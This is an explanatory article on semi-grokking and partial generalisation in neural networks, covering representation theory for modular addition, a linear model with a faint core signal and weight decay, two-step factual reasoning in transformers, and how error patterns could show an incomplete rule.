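The predicted test accuracy is three out of seven, or 43%. Longer training would not reliably improve it, because the network already fits every training pair and the data don't show where 3 belongs. Adding 3 + 3 to the training set would put 3 at position 3, because 3 + 3 must have the same total as 1 + 5. The network would then answer the other six unseen pairs correctly.

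### How well the predictions match trained networks

Liu and colleagues define predicted accuracy over all pairs, including the training pairs, so in this example it would be 17 out of 21, or 81%. They compared predicted and measured accuracy for networks that add the numbers 0 to 9, plotting each seed separately. The two agreed well, including for networks that had generalised only partly. On a task with permutations of three objects, the networks matched or exceeded the predicted accuracy, so another mechanism must have contributed.

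Trained networks often satisfied fewer equations than their data allowed. Liu and colleagues used the numbers 0 to 3 and a training set sufficient to fix every position, and obtained all the possible partial arrangements as well as the complete one. Partial arrangements are possible because the decoder can memorise that two different totals have the same answer, and then nothing forces the totals to become equal. The arrangements were better when the positions were learned faster than the decoder.

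The theory also explains why generalisation takes longer with less data. In this theory, the positions approach their final arrangement exponentially, and the slowest part takes a time proportional to 1/λ. The rate λ tends to fall as the training set shrinks, and it is zero if the data leave a position undetermined. For the numbers 0 to 9, the data usually determine the whole arrangement once the training set contains about 40% of the 55 pairs. A network that learned some relations slowly and had others left undetermined by the data would improve late and then stop partway, as in semi-grokking.

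### Does this explain semi-grokking in modular addition?

Varma and colleagues write that the representation theory does not explain semi-grokking. This claim is too strong in general, because the theory predicts partial accuracy in the addition example, but a rough count supports it for their own experiments.

With p = 113, each number's position can be treated as an angle on a circle. A training set of 1,500 pairs has about 13 pairs for each of the 113 answers. Thirteen pairs with the same answer give 12 equations, so the full set gives nearly 1,400. Leaving out swapped pairs, which add no information, reduces this to about 1,300, still more than ten equations for each unknown angle. Even 800 pairs, at the lower end of the range where ungrokking led to 70% accuracy, would give over 600 equations. The training pairs therefore almost certainly determine the whole arrangement of angles.

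The networks might still fail to use all of this information. A transformer's decoder is powerful enough to memorise answers without the network learning the right arrangement of the numbers. But this is itself a competition between memorisation and the rule, so the representation account could describe which parts of the rule are missing, while the efficiency account explains why training leaves them out.

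### A faint signal among irrelevant features

A rule can also be incomplete because the network applies it too weakly. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* analyses this in a model that sorts examples into two classes, +1 and −1. One feature, the core signal, always has the same sign as the class, but its size ε is small. The other d features are random numbers unrelated to the class. The model's output is

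θ × class + noise from the random features,

where θ is the strength of the core signal's contribution and should ideally be 1. On new examples,

test accuracy = Φ(θ / N),

where N is the norm of the weights on the random features and Φ is again the share of a normal distribution below a given value.

With 400 training examples and 360 random features, the model can use chance correlations to fit about 99.9% of the training labels early on, while test accuracy is still close to 50%. But 360 features cannot match 400 labels exactly, and the remaining error slowly strengthens the core signal. As θ grows, the model relies less on the random features, and test accuracy rises. *Statistical Vignettes* compares this sequence to the change from fixed to learned features in larger networks.

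Whether the model reaches a target accuracy depends on three conditions:

- If there are more random features than examples, the model can fit every label without the core signal, and test accuracy stays at chance.
- If there are fewer random features than examples and weight decay is weak, the model reaches the target late. The delay is proportional to 1/(ε × (1 − d/n)), where n is the number of examples, so a fainter signal takes longer to learn.
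- If weight decay is too strong, the model never reaches the target.

The effect of weight decay depends on β, which is the strength of the weight decay divided by ε × (1 − d/n). At the end of training, θ is 1 − β (or zero if β is above 1), and N is β × √(d/(n − d)). The next table applies the paper's formulas to 400 examples and 360 random features, with ε = 0.01 and a starting θ of 0.01. Times are in the model's units.

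| Weight decay | β | Final test accuracy | Time to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 3,100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 99.9% | 3,900 |
| 0.00016 | 0.16 | 96% | 5,400 |
| 0.00025 | 0.25 | 84% | Never |
| 0.0005 | 0.50 | 63% | Never |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 50% | Never |

Final test accuracy can therefore settle anywhere between chance and perfect. The run that ends at 84% would look like semi-grokking, because training accuracy would be high early on and test accuracy would rise late and only partway. Further training would not change the result, since training in this model always converges to the same solution.

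Accuracy can also settle at 84% when the core signal is at full strength (θ = 1), if there are almost as many random features as examples and N settles at 1. This resembles a network that has learned the complete rule but whose memorised answers sometimes override it.

Reducing weight decay raises the model's final accuracy, but in DeepMind's ungrokking experiments final accuracy hardly depended on weight decay. The model responds this way because the core signal is faint and using it takes large weights. Bringing θ to 1 requires weights whose squares add up to 200, compared with about 9 for fitting the labels with random features, so weight decay holds back the useful feature more than the noise. The difference counts against this explanation for the ungrokking networks, although nobody has made the same comparison for semi-grokking from random weights.

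An earlier linear model, by Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai (2024), also generalises late when the numbers of features and examples are nearly equal. According to *Statistical Vignettes*, this work also shows that the scoring method can make accuracy rise suddenly without the model learning a new representation. Suppose an answer counts as correct if its error is within a fixed tolerance, and the errors follow a normal distribution. As the standard deviation of the errors falls from three times the tolerance to one third of it, accuracy rises from 26% to 99.7%. If the standard deviation levels off at the tolerance, accuracy stays at 68%, but doubling the tolerance would raise it to 95% with the same errors. Modular-addition experiments avoid this problem because only the highest logit counts.

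### Two-step reasoning

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found a sharp division between inputs a network learns to handle and inputs it does not. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. Each fact links two entities, as in "Barack's wife is Michelle" or "Michelle was born in 1964". A two-step question, such as when Barack's wife was born, combines two facts, and the network has to answer it without writing down the intermediate step.

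The training set contained every fact, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-step question. The researchers built about 274,000 two-step training questions from the other 38,000 facts, then tested the network on two kinds of unseen question.

| Training steps | Training questions | New combinations of familiar facts | Combinations of the 5% set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | Over 99% | At most 9.2% | 0% |
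| About 700,000 | Over 99% | Nearly 100% | 0% |
| 2 million | – | – | Still no sign of generalisation |

On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, accuracy would rise late and stop at about 50%. The curve would look like semi-grokking, but the network would be getting almost all of one kind right and all of the other kind wrong.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues replaced one internal signal at a time with the corresponding signal from a slightly different question, and checked whether the answer changed. The lower layers look up the first fact and find the intermediate entity, Michelle in the example. The upper layers then look up the second fact. Since each layer has its own weights, the upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second step. Nothing in training pushes them to store a fact that is never used in that step, so they lack the facts that the researchers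 set aside.

In this case, efficiency explains why the network generalises late. For each fact, a memorising network has to store the fact itself and about 7.2 two-step answers, while the two-step circuit stores at most two copies of the fact. The circuit is therefore more efficient and eventually takes over. It still fails on the remaining questions because of the way it stores facts, not because of competition with memorised answers.

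When Wang and colleagues added more data by increasing the number of entities, but kept the same ratio of two-step questions to facts, accuracy on the facts set aside remained at zero. Larger models showed the same pattern. On another task, comparing two entities, the network did generalise to unfamiliar facts. The researchers attribute this to a different circuit.

The failure on unfamiliar facts also depends on the type of network, and in one network it was temporary. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used similar data in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, but the layers of their transformer share weights, so both reasoning steps can use the same stored facts. This network fitted its training questions after about 100,000 training steps. Over the next 200,000, it began to find the right intermediate entity for facts it had never seen combined, and its final answers became reliable after about a million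 steps.

### Grokking without the intended mechanism

A late rise in accuracy does not prove that a network has learned to reason in two steps. In another experiment, He and colleagues added training questions in which the facts they had set aside appeared only as the second step. The learning curve looked like grokking, but when they decoded the signals in the middle layers, they found that the network was not reaching its answers through the correct intermediate entity.

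The decoding method could miss an entity that the network represents in an unfamiliar form, so He and colleagues also tested whether the networks could use new facts. They continued training the networks on 2,000 new facts together with some of the old facts and two-step questions. The network without the intended circuit memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

Networks with the intended circuit were only partly successful. They could use a new fact straight away in the first step but not in the second, even though they had found the right intermediate entity. Their overall score on questions about new facts would therefore depend on the test's mix of the two kinds.

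He and colleagues tried only a few mixtures of training questions, so it is unclear how often grokking occurs without the intended circuit. Their results also mean that a network can score near 100% after learning only part of the rule, if the test set leaves out the inputs on which it fails.

### What the errors would reveal

If a network has learned only part of a rule, the inputs it gets wrong should have something in common. In modular addition, for instance, it might represent some numbers incorrectly. Grouping the errors by input number would reveal this.

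Suppose a network has placed 103 of the 113 numbers correctly and the other ten wrongly, and it fails on every unseen pair that contains one of the ten. Its test accuracy would be (103/113)², or 83%, the same as in the DeepMind example. With about 1,850 training pairs, each row of the addition table (all pairs with the same first number) contains about 97 unseen pairs. The errors would be distributed as follows.

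| Cause of the errors | Errors in each of the ten rows | Errors in each of the other 103 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Ten misplaced numbers | About 97 | About 9 |
| Random scatter | About 16 | About 16 |

If the errors were scattered at random, most rows would have an error count within about four of the average. The network makes more than 1,800 errors in total, so a single run would be enough to tell these patterns apart.

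Competition between circuits would probably not scatter errors completely at random. In a training set of 1,500 pairs, each number appears about 27 times on average, but the rarest appear only about 15 times. If storing an answer also disturbs other pairs that share a number, frequent numbers might have more errors. An incomplete representation should instead produce more errors on rare numbers, because fewer equations fix their positions. Comparing each number's error rate with its frequency in the training set could therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

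The wrong answers can help show whether a network relies too heavily on one frequency or has memorised answers that interfere with the rule. If the trigonometric algorithm used only frequency 14 with p = 113, the strongest wrong answers would be those that differ from the correct one by 8. They are its neighbours at that frequency because 14 × 8 is one less than 113. A network that relied too heavily on this frequency would often be wrong by exactly 8, whereas interference from memorised answers should not produce this regular pattern.

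In the DeepMind sweep, 12–16% of unseen pairs had their mirror image in the training set. Researchers should analyse these pairs separately, since a memorising circuit may ignore order and so answer them correctly without the rule. If the network at 83% accuracy contains such a circuit, its accuracy on the remaining pairs is about 80%, and the equivalent figure for the run that paused at 55% would be about 49%. If the network does no better on the mirrored pairs than on the others, its memorising circuit probably stores (a, b) and (b, a) separately.

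Clustered errors are stronger evidence for an incomplete rule if they remain after frequency filtering. Longer training is a less reliable test. It did not help the ordinary transformer use unfamiliar facts, but the transformer with shared weights eventually learned to use them. Even in the simple addition model, a relation that the data barely determine can take a very long time to form.

A more direct test would be to change which pairs the network trains on while keeping the total the same. If a network fails on pairs that contain ten particular numbers, researchers could replace some of its other training pairs with pairs containing those numbers and continue training. If the network's representation is incomplete, it should improve on those numbers in particular. The efficiency account predicts little change in overall accuracy, because the number of answers to memorise stays the same.
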